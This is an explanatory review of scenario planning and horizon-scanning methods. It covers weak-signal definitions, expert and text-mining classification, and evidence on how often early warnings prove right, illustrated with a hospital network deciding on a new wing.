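# Scenario planning and structured foresight protocols: signals, convergence, timing, and the evidence on whether they improve judgement

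## What structured foresight is and what it is compared with

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Governments use it for policies that have to outlast the next election, and companies use it for long-term investments. A structured foresight protocol is a fixed sequence of steps from early signs of change, through scenarios, to a decision. Unlike a good conversation about the future, a protocol has stated rules at each step that settle in advance how a team will collect and use evidence.

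A forecast is a statement that can later be scored, about what will happen or how probable it is. "70% chance of rain tomorrow" is a forecast. Foresight usually produces scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures and how they come about, written without claiming that they will happen.

Official handbooks tend to distinguish foresight from forecasting by method. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes most forecasting models as projections of past trends that rest on a fixed view of how a system works. Such models become less reliable over long periods because the system itself changes, which futures thinking is supposed to allow for. The United Nations Development Programme's *Foresight for Strategic Planning Toolkit* (2026) distinguishes the two by evidence instead. It describes forecasters as relying mainly on established data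 and measurable trends, and foresight practitioners as looking for early, uncertain signs that could upset forecasters' assumptions.

Both descriptions fit an economic model better than they fit forecasting in general. A person can put a probability on a one-off event with no trend behind it, and can revise that probability when something unexpected happens. Scoring is a firmer difference. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and only forty happen, the forecaster has a poor record. Scenarios don't produce a record that can be checked this way. The Government Office for Science says that no single scenario will come true, though parts of several probably will, and it is hard to imagine a future that would contradict that claim. The two activities can still overlap, because a team that attaches a probability to a clearly worded scenario has made a forecast.

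### Where the methods came from

Scenario work began in two places in the 1950s. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, Herman Kahn described possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them, which he called scenarios. In France, Gaston Berger founded a centre for what he called *la prospective*. His scenarios described desirable futures that officials could use to guide public policy. Handbooks still include both approaches. Exploratory scenarios describe what might happen, while techniques such as backcasting start from a preferred future and work back to the steps that would lead there.

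The oil company Shell brought scenario planning into business. In 1968 Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, drew a grid for a long-range planning exercise. One side showed how much natural gas would be available, and the other showed whether the French government would loosen its oil regime. No surviving notes explain why he chose those two factors. Wack began scenario work for the whole group in 1971, and the oil shock of 1973 made other large companies want scenarios too. Much of the method's fame rests on Shell's own account of how well its scenarios served it, which is weak evidence because it comes from one company after the event.

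In 1975 the strategy scholar Igor Ansoff added the idea of the weak signal. He argued that vague early signs precede most of the surprises that hurt firms, and that a firm should match its response to what it knows, taking cheap, reversible steps while the signs are vague and making larger commitments as they become clearer. Foresight took from Ansoff its interest in scanning for early signs and the question of when to act on them.

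The tradition that grew out of Kahn and Wack's work is called intuitive logics. A team builds a few contrasting, plausible stories from research and its own judgement, without a formal model. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call it the standard scenario method.

### The steps of a typical protocol

Suppose a regional hospital network is deciding whether to build a new inpatient wing. The wing would take years to build and decades to pay for, and it makes sense only if patients keep filling beds. But hospital-level care at home may be spreading. Nurses visit patients who would otherwise be in a ward, and devices send the patients' readings to a clinical team. The planners have noticed three things.

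- (A) Insurers are starting to pay for hospital-level care at home.
- (B) Regulators have cleared remote-monitoring devices.
- (C) Ward nurses are in short supply.

None of these settles the question alone. Payment without monitoring might produce a small programme for the easiest patients, and a monitoring pilot might end when its grant runs out if there is no payment to sustain it. The nurse shortage is harder still to interpret, because it makes a new wing difficult to staff, which favours care at home, but home care needs nurses too.

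The first step is horizon scanning, the systematic search across many sources for signals, which are observed events or developments that may indicate a larger change. The Government Office for Science suggests that each member of a scanning group write one short article a week on something new and why it might matter, so that ten people produce sixty in six weeks. UNDP recommends a "signals sprint" of two to four weeks.

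The team then classifies the signals it has found as weak or strong. Weak signals are early, little noticed and open to several readings, while strong signals are widely noticed, growing and well enough understood to plan for. The team also looks for the drivers behind the signals, which are the forces it expects to shape the outcome that the decision depends on. The Government Office for Science has teams map each driver by its importance and by how certain its outcome is. Important drivers call for action now if their outcomes are certain and go into the scenarios if they are uncertain. The team monitors uncertain drivers of little importance and sets the rest aside.

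The next step is to combine the signals, and this is where the handbooks are least precise. In Uzbekistan, a UNDP team working on the country's move to a green economy collected more than 450 signals and grouped them into 22 drivers by looking for common themes. UNDP acknowledges that different people will group the same signals in very different ways and considers this a strength, which it may be if the aim is to get a varied group talking. But a theme is only a judgement that some signals belong together, whereas a convergence hypothesis is a testable claim that several signals will interact to produce a stated outcome by a stated date. For the hospital, the hypothesis would be that A, B and C together will move a given share of patients out of the wards by a given year, and the planners could check that year whether it was wrong.

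The team builds scenarios from the combined drivers and may then give each a probability, though many practitioners decline to do so. The Government Office for Science has teams test a policy against every scenario and ask where it would fail. This is known as stress-testing or wind-tunnelling, and it requires no probabilities. A hospital board with money for only one building may need more than this to decide.

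The last two steps are timing and monitoring. Setting the timing means finding the action window, the period when acting is neither wastefully early nor too late, given how long preparation takes. Monitoring means watching indicators, observable facts chosen in advance that would make a scenario more or less probable. The hospital, for example, could track how many insurers pay for home care at the full hospital rate.

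No handbook sets out exactly this sequence, and no standard protocol exists. The Government Office for Science offers twelve tools and seven "pathways" through them, the shortest of which fits into one day and the longest of which can take months. UNDP uses seven phases borrowed from the University of Houston: framing, scanning, sense-making, futuring, visioning, designing and adapting. The sequence above doesn't include visioning, in which a team agrees on the future it wants, and UNDP has no separate phase for weighing scenarios. Both handbooks present this freedom as a virtue, and for practitioners it probably is one. But it makes it harder to find out whether "structured foresight" works, because two teams can both say that they used it and have almost no step in common. Evidence about one step, such as scanning, is also of little use in judging the others.

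### SWOT and the two-by-two matrix

A hospital board that has never heard of structured foresight has very likely come across SWOT, a list of an organisation's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Strengths and weaknesses are internal, such as skills, budget or equipment, while opportunities and threats come from outside. A group of up to a dozen people fills in four boxes on a wall, which takes about two hours in the Government Office for Science version. The office warns that groups tend to dwell on threats and to be too confident about their strengths.

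For the hospital network, the boxes might hold a good clinical reputation (strength), ageing wards (weakness), insurers' new willingness to pay for care at home (opportunity) and the shortage of nurses (threat). But payment for home care is an opportunity if the network runs the service and a threat if a competitor does. The Government Office for Science gives a similar example, a university department that listed "changes to policy" under both opportunities and threats. SWOT lets the group record such a fact but does not help it work out whether the fact will turn out to be an opportunity or a threat.

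The two-by-two scenario matrix is the other tool a newcomer is likely to meet. The team picks two important and uncertain drivers, draws them as crossing axes, and writes a story for each of the four quadrants, usually set ten to twenty years ahead. In *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), the Government Office for Science gives a simple example for British officials. One axis runs from a UK that leads in innovation to a UK that follows, and the other runs from open nations to closed ones. A trade policy that looks sensible in an open world where Britain leads may look foolish in a closed world where it follows, and the exercise is meant to make officials notice this before they commit.

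Critics sometimes call tools of this kind "single-axis" because people sort factors one at a time, into boxes or onto scales, with no account of how the factors affect one another and no dates. This is mostly true of SWOT as people ordinarily use it. The office's version ends with half an hour on relationships between the boxes, but participants only pair an inside factor with an outside one, such as a strength that helps with an opportunity or a weakness that makes a threat worse. They don't have to consider what two outside developments would do together. That is the main question for the hospital, since payment for home care matters much more once the monitoring devices exist.

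The label fits the scenario matrix badly, because a matrix has two axes, makes people imagine both drivers at once, and produces stories that unfold over time. A fairer, narrower criticism would be that drivers that reinforce each other make poor axes, although these are the drivers a convergence hypothesis is about. The Government Office for Science asks teams to choose independent axes so that the four worlds differ in interesting ways. A good writer can put the interaction back into the stories, but the method doesn't require it.

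### Four meanings of better judgement

Advocates of foresight say that it improves judgement, and this can mean at least four things.

It can mean more accurate forecasts. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help people decide which days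 to carry an umbrella.

It can mean more coherent beliefs, ones that fit together under the rules of probability. A planner who thinks it more probable that insurers will pay for home care *and* nurses will stay scarce than that insurers will pay at all has made an error, whatever happens later. So has a team that assigns probabilities adding up to 130% to four scenarios that do not overlap and cover every possibility. Perfectly coherent beliefs can still be entirely wrong, but a researcher can check coherence immediately instead of waiting ten years.

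Better judgement can also mean better decisions, meaning choices that were sensible given what people could have known. The hospital board might build the wing in stages, or design wards that it could convert to other uses. Luck affects how a decision turns out, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was sensible. Scenarios also have to lead to an actual decision. Chermack and colleagues describe a study by Wade and co-authors of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies published. Most of the companies gave little detail on how the scenarios had informed strategy, and only some could point to a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. The rest may have had excellent scenarios, but they could not point to better decisions that resulted from them.

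Last, it can mean better results for the organisation, which for the hospital would be sound finances and patients who recover. Most boards care about this meaning above all, but it is the hardest to establish. Luck and competitors also affect results, and organisations that can spare staff for foresight may be better run to begin with. The Government Office for Science concedes that it "will be hard" to prove, after the event, that a good outcome came from futures work.

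Chermack and colleagues claim that scenario planning makes strategies more flexible, widens mental models and increases trust between participants. These benefits fall mostly under the last two meanings, or under none of the four. They present the method as a help to managers "without trying to predict the future". In one of their cases, the result depends on which meaning is used. In 2005 the director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team picked from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took commercial spaceflight seriously. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, closer to what the centre had always done. Over the following years the centre took up one of the rejected ideas, a role as a link between NASA and its commercial and international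 partners. An insider with more than thirty years at NASA led the study, and we can't know what the centre would have done without the scenarios. By this account, the exercise failed to change the decision it was made for but may still have changed the organisation.

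## Finding signals and classifying them as weak or strong

A scanning team needs to know what it is looking for, but researchers do not agree on what a weak signal is. In *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, van Veen and Ortt (2021) reviewed 152 papers on how top managers notice early signs of change. Only 68 described what a weak signal was, and the most common description appeared five times.

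### Ansoff's stages of knowledge

Commentators had blamed corporate surprises before the oil crisis of 1973 on a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. But most of the firms that the crisis caught out had such systems, as Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, pointed out. He thought that planners waited for information definite enough to plan with, and that by then they had too little time to respond. He distinguished five stages in what a firm may know about a threat or an opportunity:

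1. The firm senses that something disruptive is coming but cannot say what.
2. It knows where the disruption will come from.
3. It knows what form the disruption will take, how serious it will be and when it will arrive.
4. It knows how to respond.
5. It can estimate what the response will achieve.

A signal is weaker when the firm knows fewer of these things. The hospital planners might begin with a vague worry that their beds will not stay full, then identify care at home as the cause, then estimate how many patients will leave the wards and by when. *Strategic issue management* (Ansoff, 1980) later described separate management systems for strong and weak signals, which respond without waiting for the next planning round.

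Signals do not necessarily gain strength steadily as they move through the stages. *Contextualising weak signals* (Ahlqvist and Uotila, 2020) criticises the picture of a signal as an embryo that grows into a full-blown trend, because it leaves out the observer's context and position. For example, an insurer writing the payment rules for home care may already know what is coming and when, while the hospital has only a vague worry about the same development.

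### Hiltunen's signal, issue and interpretation

Elina Hiltunen, a Finnish futures researcher, divides a "future sign" into three dimensions. The signal is what people can see or hear, the issue is the development behind it, and the interpretation is what someone takes it to mean. She adapted the scheme from the American philosopher Charles Peirce. Kuusi and Hiltunen (2007), in *The Signification Process of the Future Sign*, explain it with a road sign, where the coloured piece of metal is the signal, the dangerous bend is the issue, and the driver's understanding that the bend is dangerous is the interpretation.

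Each dimension can grow without the others. Newspapers might print hundreds of articles about hospital care at home while very few patients receive it, so the signal is large but the issue is small. Or thousands of patients in a neighbouring region might already receive it while the hospital board thinks it is a temporary experiment.

Kuusi and Hiltunen also separate signs that come from the issue itself from signs that people make about it. A meteor heading for Earth first appears as a spot of light that grows as it approaches, whether or not anyone is watching. Newspaper articles about the meteor depend on what the writers think of it. Journalists may publish far more than an issue deserves, which Kuusi and Hiltunen call hype, or someone may suppress the news, which they call censorship. The distinction matters for text mining because most of what the software counts is signs that people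 make.

### Van Veen and Ortt's unified definition

Van Veen and Ortt tried to merge the 68 descriptions into one by breaking them into 30 keywords and counting how often each appeared. About 63% of the descriptions mentioned a phenomenon such as an event or a trend, and 41% said it was emerging, but 23 of the keywords appeared in a tenth of the descriptions or fewer. Combining the most frequent keywords gave "an emerging phenomenon with significant impact", which fits a strong signal just as well. They then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar items, and concluded that a signal's weakness depends on how little the perceiver knows about it.

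They define a weak signal as someone's perception of a strategically relevant phenomenon that is distant from that person's frame of reference, meaning what the person already knows and believes. Their example is Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who saw a video of the iPhone's launch in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. He did not know about the subscription model that would make it affordable to many people, so the signal was too far from what he knew about selling phones for him to interpret it correctly.

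Under this definition, a signal can also become weaker as someone thinks about it. A manager who is used to online platforms may notice that former customers are now buying through them, which is a new and stranger thought. Likewise, the hospital's planners may be familiar with insurers' payments, monitoring devices and the nurse shortage individually, but not with the combination.

This definition is the clearest of the three about why people overlook weak signals, but it is still a proposal. Van Veen and Ortt derived it from the words other researchers used, and they did not test whether distance predicts which signals managers miss. They suggest borrowing measures from research on psychological distance and leave later studies to test whether those measures work for weak signals.

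### Does weakness belong to the signal or to the observer?

In *What is a weak signal?*, Mikko Dufva (2019) of Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, defines a weak signal as an indicator of a potentially emerging issue. By this definition, a signal can exist without an observer, which many researchers dispute. Venugopal (2025) reviewed 116 papers in *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* and found one camp that places weak signals "in the ears of the listener", a phrase from Mendonça and co-authors, and another that treats them as things in the environment that people can detect. Most researchers who use text mining belong to the second camp without saying so. Cevolini, who criticises the distinction between weak and strong signals, argues that a signal always depends on interpretation, so every signal is weak and the word "strong" adds nothing.

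Much of this dispute goes away once a team separates how many patients receive hospital-level care at home, and how fast that number is growing, from how well the hospital's finance committee understands home care. "Weak" can describe either, so a team that records a single label will eventually confuse the two. For example, the network's cardiologists may have used remote monitoring for years, so the approval of new devices would be a strong signal to them and a weak one to the finance committee.

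Van Veen and Ortt criticise experiments on weak signals for rarely checking whether participants found the signals weak. Researchers usually took the signals from outside experts, so some published findings about weak signals may be about strong ones.

### Where scanners look and what they miss

*Horizon Scanning* (Schindler, Guadarrama Baena and Lammert, 2021), a guide for the European Environment Agency, advises scanners to look beyond mainstream research and media, because weak signals often appear in one region and few people notice them. It suggests blogs, forums, art, crowdsourcing platforms, conferences and conversations. Venugopal's review found more unusual sources, including science fiction and ideas that earlier foresight projects had discarded.

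Wide reading does not help if the organisation then ignores what its scanners find. Ansoff described three filters between an event and a decision, and Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, explain how they work:

- The surveillance filter consists of the methods and sources that a team uses. Hospital planners who read only hospital journals may never see an insurer's announcement.
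- The mentality filter consists of what people already believe. Planners who have seen earlier home-care pilots fail may read the announcement and dismiss it.
- The power filter consists of the interests of those who decide. A manager whose career depends on the new wing has a reason to delay or bury the news.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals* cites the American housing bubble as an example. There were many danger signs as early as 2001, but Northern Rock, Countrywide, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch largely ignored them. Such cases are easy to find once the outcome is known. Schindler and colleagues list five biases that scanners should watch for: hindsight bias (overestimating how predictable an event was), confirmation bias, anchoring on the first thing found, avoiding options with unknown outcomes, and following the crowd.

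Ilmola and Kuusi add that a filter has a width and a depth. A wide filter lets in many kinds of signal, along with much noise. A deep one lets the group examine a few signals closely. They expected an open question to widen the filter, and repeated rounds of argument to deepen it. They expected group discussion to deepen the filter but also narrow it, because people who talk together tend to settle on a shared view. They compared four group processes at a global energy company in 2004 and concluded that the objectives and the scanning method had a major effect on the outcome. One company is limited evidence for a general rule, but the advice that follows is easy to adopt. A team can collect signals widely, from people working separately, before anyone has to defend one in a meeting.

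Deciding systematically where to look for signals may matter more than having better tools. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* describes research on 118 companies in which the most vigilant were more systematic about this than the rest but did not differ in their tools and methods. This is a correlation, and the more systematic companies may also be better run in other ways. Venugopal cites a similar finding by van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub that high-performing managers deliberately exposed themselves to information that did not fit their view of the world.

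### Classifying signals by expert rating

Most teams classify signals by asking people. Someone writes a short description of each signal, and each rater scores it alone, often from 1 to 5, on four questions:

- Novelty: how unfamiliar is this to well-informed people in the field?
- Likelihood: how probable is it that this grows into something larger?
- Impact: how much would it change the decision if it did?
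- Time horizon: how long would that take?

The raters then compare scores and discuss the signals on which they differ most. A typical weak signal is novel, uncertain and some years off, with a large possible impact, while a typical strong signal is familiar, likely and near. There is no standard set of scales or cut-offs, so two teams can classify the same signal differently without either making a mistake.

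Teams often multiply likelihood by impact to get a single priority score, which pushes weak signals down the list. Suppose a weak signal has a 10% likelihood and an impact of 5, and a strong one has a 90% likelihood and an impact of 2. The products are 0.5 and 1.8, so the strong signal ranks higher. A team that ranks all its signals this way will end up with a list of things people already knew. Teams can avoid this by keeping the four scores separate and reserving some places on the list for signals with high novelty and high impact.

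Averaging scores can also hide useful disagreement. If a finance director who has negotiated with insurers for a year gives home-care payments a 1 for novelty and a ward manager gives them a 5, the average of 3 matches neither view. The gap is more useful than the average because it shows that someone in the organisation knows things a colleague does not.

Novelty scores may also be too low because managers rate signals as more familiar than they are. Van Veen and Ortt point out that managers do not like to look ignorant about things it is their job to know. Anonymity should help. At the energy company Ilmola and Kuusi studied, employees submitted observations anonymously through a website, and each employee then rated 40 randomly chosen observations for their relevance to the company's future.

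Time horizon is probably the hardest of the four to judge. Sitra gives the example of a "TV monocle" from 1938, a device like a telephone receiver with a small screen and a speaker. It never became popular, yet people now watch most of their videos on mobile phones. An expert who gave it a high impact score in 1938 would have been right that people would watch video on a handheld device, but several decades too early.

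A quicker test uses five yes-or-no questions instead of scales. *Weak signals in organizational learning* (2010), a blog post, quotes them from a report by the Finnish research centre VTT. Do your colleagues laugh? Do they say that it will never happen? Does it cause confusion? Has nobody heard of it before? Do they want you to stop talking about it? If every answer is yes, you have "an excellent weak signal". The test is useful against the mentality filter because ridicule becomes a reason to look again. But colleagues also laugh at bad ideas, which can get five yeses too, so the test can only pick out candidates.

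### Classifying signals by counting words

Expert rating is slow, and its results depend on which experts take part. In 2012 Janghyeok Yoon proposed an alternative based on text mining, the automatic analysis of large document collections. He applied it to web news, and others have since used it on patents, journal abstracts and social media.

The analyst first chooses a collection of documents and divides it into equal periods, such as years. Software cleans the text, for example by removing very common words and reducing "hospitals" to "hospital". It then counts how often each remaining term appears in each period and works out the term's visibility:

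Visibility = (mentions ÷ documents in the period) × (1 − time weight × periods elapsed)

Dividing by the number of documents corrects for any growth in the collection. The bracket on the right gives older mentions less weight. "Periods elapsed" is the number of periods between the one in question and the latest, so it is zero for the latest. The analyst sets the time weight, often at 0.05.

Suppose the hospital's planners collect 1,000 health-care news articles for each of three years and count the phrase "hospital at home". The figures are invented.

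| Year | Mentions | Documents | Periods elapsed | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.010 × 0.90 = 0.009 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 × 0.95 = 0.019 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.040 × 1.00 = 0.040 |

Visibility grows from 0.009 to 0.040 in two steps, so the average growth per step is √(0.040 ÷ 0.009) − 1, or about 111%. The phrase's average frequency is (10 + 20 + 40) ÷ 3, or about 23 mentions a year.

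The analyst does the same for every term and plots average frequency against growth. One cut-off on each axis divides the plot into four classes:

| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| **High average frequency** | Well known but not strong | Strong signal |
| **Low average frequency** | Latent signal | Weak signal |

"Hospital at home" is growing fast, so it is a weak signal if its frequency is below the cut-off and a strong one if it is above. Suppose the planners track five terms that average 5, 10, 15, 23 and 200 mentions a year, where "hospital at home" has 23 and "staffing" has 200. If the cut-off is the mean, about 51, "hospital at home" is a weak signal. If the cut-off is the median, 15, it is a strong one. It also becomes strong if the planners keep the mean but drop "staffing" as too general to track, because the mean of the other four terms is about 13. A few words in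 any collection are far more common than the rest, so the mean and the median will usually be far apart. An analyst should therefore report which signals change class when the cut-off moves.

The time weight gives every term the same boost in apparent growth, so it does not change how terms rank by growth. For example, a term with a steady 20 mentions a year would have visibilities of 0.018, 0.019 and 0.020, an apparent growth of about 5% a year from the weighting alone. If the growth cut-off is the average for all terms, the weight does not change any term's class. If the cut-off is zero, it can, because a term whose mentions fall by 4% a year would count as growing. With a weight of 0.05, the bracket in the formula reaches zero after 20 periods and then turns negative, so an analyst who switches from yearly to monthly counts has to choose a smaller weight.

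Yoon's method includes a second map based on the number of documents that contain a term, rather than the number of mentions. This keeps one long report that repeats a phrase 40 times from skewing the results. A term counts as a signal only if it falls in the same class on both maps. In *WISDOM*, Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2024) criticise the method for discarding terms that qualify on only one map and for relying on single words, which are often hard to interpret.

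A larger limitation is that the map measures only part of what people mean by a weak signal. It shows whether a term is rare and growing, but not whether the development is ambiguous or would matter to the decision. The nurse shortage could decide whether the new wing can open, but it would probably land among the "well known but not strong" terms because people write about it constantly and at a steady rate. Hype can also make a minor development look important. If 40 websites copy one insurer's press release, the software counts 40 mentions.

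Venugopal also finds that most studies of these methods use cases whose outcomes the researchers already know, which makes early signs relatively easy to find. The next section covers how often signals that people flag in advance turn out to be right.

### Topic models and WISDOM

Ebadi and colleagues, who work for Canadian government research bodies, tried to solve the problem with Yoon's use of single words by counting topics instead. Their framework, WISDOM, uses a topic model, which groups documents by subject without being given the subjects. They tested it on 9,046 scientific publications about underwater sensing from 2004 to 2021.

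A language model first converted each title and abstract into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. Software then compressed these lists, found 73 dense clusters of similar papers, and picked out the words that distinguished each cluster, or topic. Other software summarised a sample of papers from each topic and wrote a headline to label it. Finally, the team divided the 18 years into three six-year periods and drew a four-class map for each, with a topic's average share of the papers on one axis and the growth of that share on the other.

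Eighteen topics were weak signals in at least one period, and five were strong signals. None of the weak signals became strong in a later period, and only one, underwater imaging, stayed weak for two consecutive periods. Either none of these 18 topics was the start of a major development, or the map is a poor way to find the ones that are. One field and three periods are too few to tell which.

Some of the output is odd. A topic labelled "China's Military Modernization" has "chick", "parent" and "young" as its characteristic words for 2015. Another, on deep learning for detecting underwater objects, contains only 19 papers. It still appears on the map as well known but not strong in all three periods, including 2004 to 2009, before deep learning became popular. Its label probably describes only some of the papers in the cluster.

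The clustering step is a more serious problem for anyone looking for weak signals. The software sets aside papers that don't resemble enough others, and Ebadi and colleagues removed these outliers. The 73 topics contain about 4,800 papers in total, so nearly half of the collection belonged to no topic. Since the smallest topic had 12 papers, a new idea that only one or two groups have published would most likely be among the papers removed.

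The process is faster and more consistent than a panel of experts, and it can cover far more papers. Ebadi and colleagues also describe it as objective and unbiased, but it still relies on human judgement. Experts wrote the search query, and the team chose English-language papers, six-year periods and the cut-offs, and checked the labels by hand. Ebadi and colleagues acknowledge that publications do not show confidential projects, and that some technologies emerge before anyone writes a paper about them.

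### Language models as scanners

Large language models avoid several limitations of counting words. A model can identify "hospital at home" and "acute care in the community" as the same thing, and detect that 40 articles repeat one press release. It can process material in many languages and explain in a sentence why a document might matter to a hospital planning a new wing. It can also give each signal a first score for novelty or impact, which human raters can correct.

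There is much less evidence on whether using software improves scanning. Venugopal studied a scenario project called SBS 2035 and student groups working on six South American countries, and also interviewed foresight experts. He found that machines did not seem to improve the detection of weak signals. Experts mostly already knew what was in the output, while novices found it useful. The studies were small and observational, and both cases used an older kind of topic model, so the result does not show how well the language models of 2026 can scan. It does fit van Veen and Ortt's definition, because the same output can be close to what an expert knows and far from what a novice knows. A trial that uses only one of these groups will therefore give a misleading result.

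Venugopal also found that Ansoff's filters remained when people used machines, and that the machines seemed to amplify them. This is probably because people still choose the sources and write the instructions. A planner who asks a model for "trends in hospital construction" has set a narrow surveillance filter, and the model will return a long and convincing list that stays within it. Asking for any development that could leave hospital beds empty is closer to the wide brief that Ilmola and Kuusi recommend. A team can also word the request several ways and look first at anything that appears in only one answer.

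A model can only work with what someone has recorded. In the hospital, a ward manager may have noticed that more families are asking to take patients home early, but neither a word count nor a language model can find this until someone writes it down. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, argues that generative AI handles explicit knowledge well but does not capture experienced people's tacit sense that something is changing before any document or indicator shows it. Yuan proposes building systems that would record such impressions over months or years and check them with the experts. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether this would work or how often the experts' impressions are right.

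## How often early signals prove right

Scanners can miss a signal that mattered or flag one that did not. A hospital that overlooks the spread of care at home may build a wing it cannot fill. If it takes every pilot scheme seriously, it may spend years preparing for changes that never come. Flagging more signals usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Measuring both false alarms and missed signals requires reviewing everything the scanners looked at, including the signals they dismissed. Few organisations keep that list. People are also more likely to remember a warning if the issue later reaches the news than if it comes to nothing. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, for example, reports that the team's 2020 scan identified the risk of diseases passing from animals to people before the Covid-19 pandemic. One success shows little about a scan's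 accuracy unless we also know how many of its other flags failed. The paper also acknowledges that the 2020 scan had not considered how such a pandemic might affect conservation, which was the scan's purpose.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

As an invented example, suppose the hospital's scanners collect 1,000 signals, of which 20 will turn out to matter. The scanners catch 70% of those 20 and dismiss 90% of the rest.

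| | Will matter | Will not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| **Dismissed** | 6 | 882 | 888 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The scanners flag 112 signals, of which 14 matter, or one in eight. Most of the flags are false alarms even though the scanners are usually right, because unimportant signals outnumber important ones by 49 to 1 and a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The share of all signals that matter, called the base rate, is 2% here. If it were 20%, the same scanners would flag 220 signals and be right about 140 of them, or 64%. The share of flagged signals that matter therefore shows little about the scanners' skill unless we also know the base rate.

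Doctors have the same problem with screening tests, and researchers who evaluate horizon scans have borrowed their terms. Sensitivity is the share of important signals that the scanners catch (70% here). Specificity is the share of unimportant signals that they correctly dismiss (90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged signals that prove important (12.5%).

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for scanning. These scanners classify 896 of the 1,000 signals correctly, but a team that dismissed every signal would get 980 right. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct flags only from one in eight to about one in six, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% would make 14 flags in 24 correct. A second look at the flagged signals therefore improves the list more than a wider search does, although it won't recover the six real signals that the scanners missed.

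A hit rate of one in eight may still be good enough. If each flag takes two days to investigate, the hospital does 16 days of work for each useful warning, which is little compared with the cost of an empty wing. If the hospital set up a task force and made a public commitment for each flag, acting on the same list would be ruinous. This is a good reason to follow Ansoff's advice to respond to vague signs with cheap, reversible steps.

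### Conservation scans

In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, explain that this oversight helped persuade Bill Sutherland to start an annual scan for issues that could affect the world's biodiversity.

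The first scan, in 2009, chose 15 little-known topics. After the tenth, the organisers went back to those 15 and assessed how each had developed in the scientific literature and the news. They reported the results in *Ten Years On*:

- Five topics appeared to have had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental uses of mobile sensors.
- Six had moderate effects.
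- One had low effects.
- Three had not emerged.

The success rate is a third if only widespread effects count and 73% if moderate ones count too. Sutherland and Ockendon tell a general audience that "almost all" of the issues have become more important, which is generous, since three of the 15 never emerged.

Even a third is much better than one in eight, but it is hard to say how impressive it is, because the organisers judged their own scan and had no comparison group. Researchers and journalists might have written more about any 15 environmental topics over those ten years. The review also covered only topics that the scan had published, so it did not count the developments the scan missed. The scans are cheap, though. Sutherland and Ockendon put the budget at £9,000 a year at most, or £1,800 for each of the five topics with widespread effects, not counting the participants' time.

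The scans already produce most of the data for a better test. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe how 26 participants scored 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact, discussed 35 of them at a workshop and published the top 15. If the organisers reviewed the whole list in 2036, they could see how many of the 70 or so rejected issues had become important, and whether issues with higher scores had become important more often.

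### Early warnings of new health technologies

Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, checked predictions by Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre of which new health technologies would have a large impact. They compared the predictions with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later. The Centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that experts judged to have had a large impact (sensitivity) and had correctly left 73% of the others unflagged (specificity). Only 14% of the technologies it flagged were judged to have had a large impact.

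When the centre dismissed a technology, it was right 98% of the time. But the figures imply that only about 6% of the technologies had a large impact, so dismissing all of them would have been right about 94% of the time. The sensitivity is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%. Its width suggests that only about seven technologies turned out to be important and that the centre flagged five of them. If it had missed two more, its sensitivity would have been 43%. Simpson and colleagues call the accuracy acceptable, which seems fair if a flag leads only to a short assessment.

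In 2001, at the request of the US agency that runs Medicare, panels of experts estimated how likely various medical innovations were to be in widespread use within 20 years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, asked new panels, which included some of the original experts, to judge 17 of these forecasts. The new panels rated 15 close to correct or directionally correct, and two wrong.

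The criteria were lenient, and Shekelle and Goldman wrote them long after the forecasts. An unlikely innovation that had not arrived counted as "close to correct" as long as researchers were still working on it. The 2001 panel gave five Alzheimer's innovations probabilities of 30% or 40% each. The reviewers thought none would arrive by 2021, yet rated four of the forecasts close to correct and one directionally correct. If none did arrive, the panel's Brier score for the five was 0.13. Saying 50% for each would have scored 0.25, which is worse, and saying 10% would have scored 0.01, which is better. Five forecasts are too few to show that the panel was too optimistic, because even if its probabilities were right and the innovations were independent, there was about an 11% chance that none would arrive.

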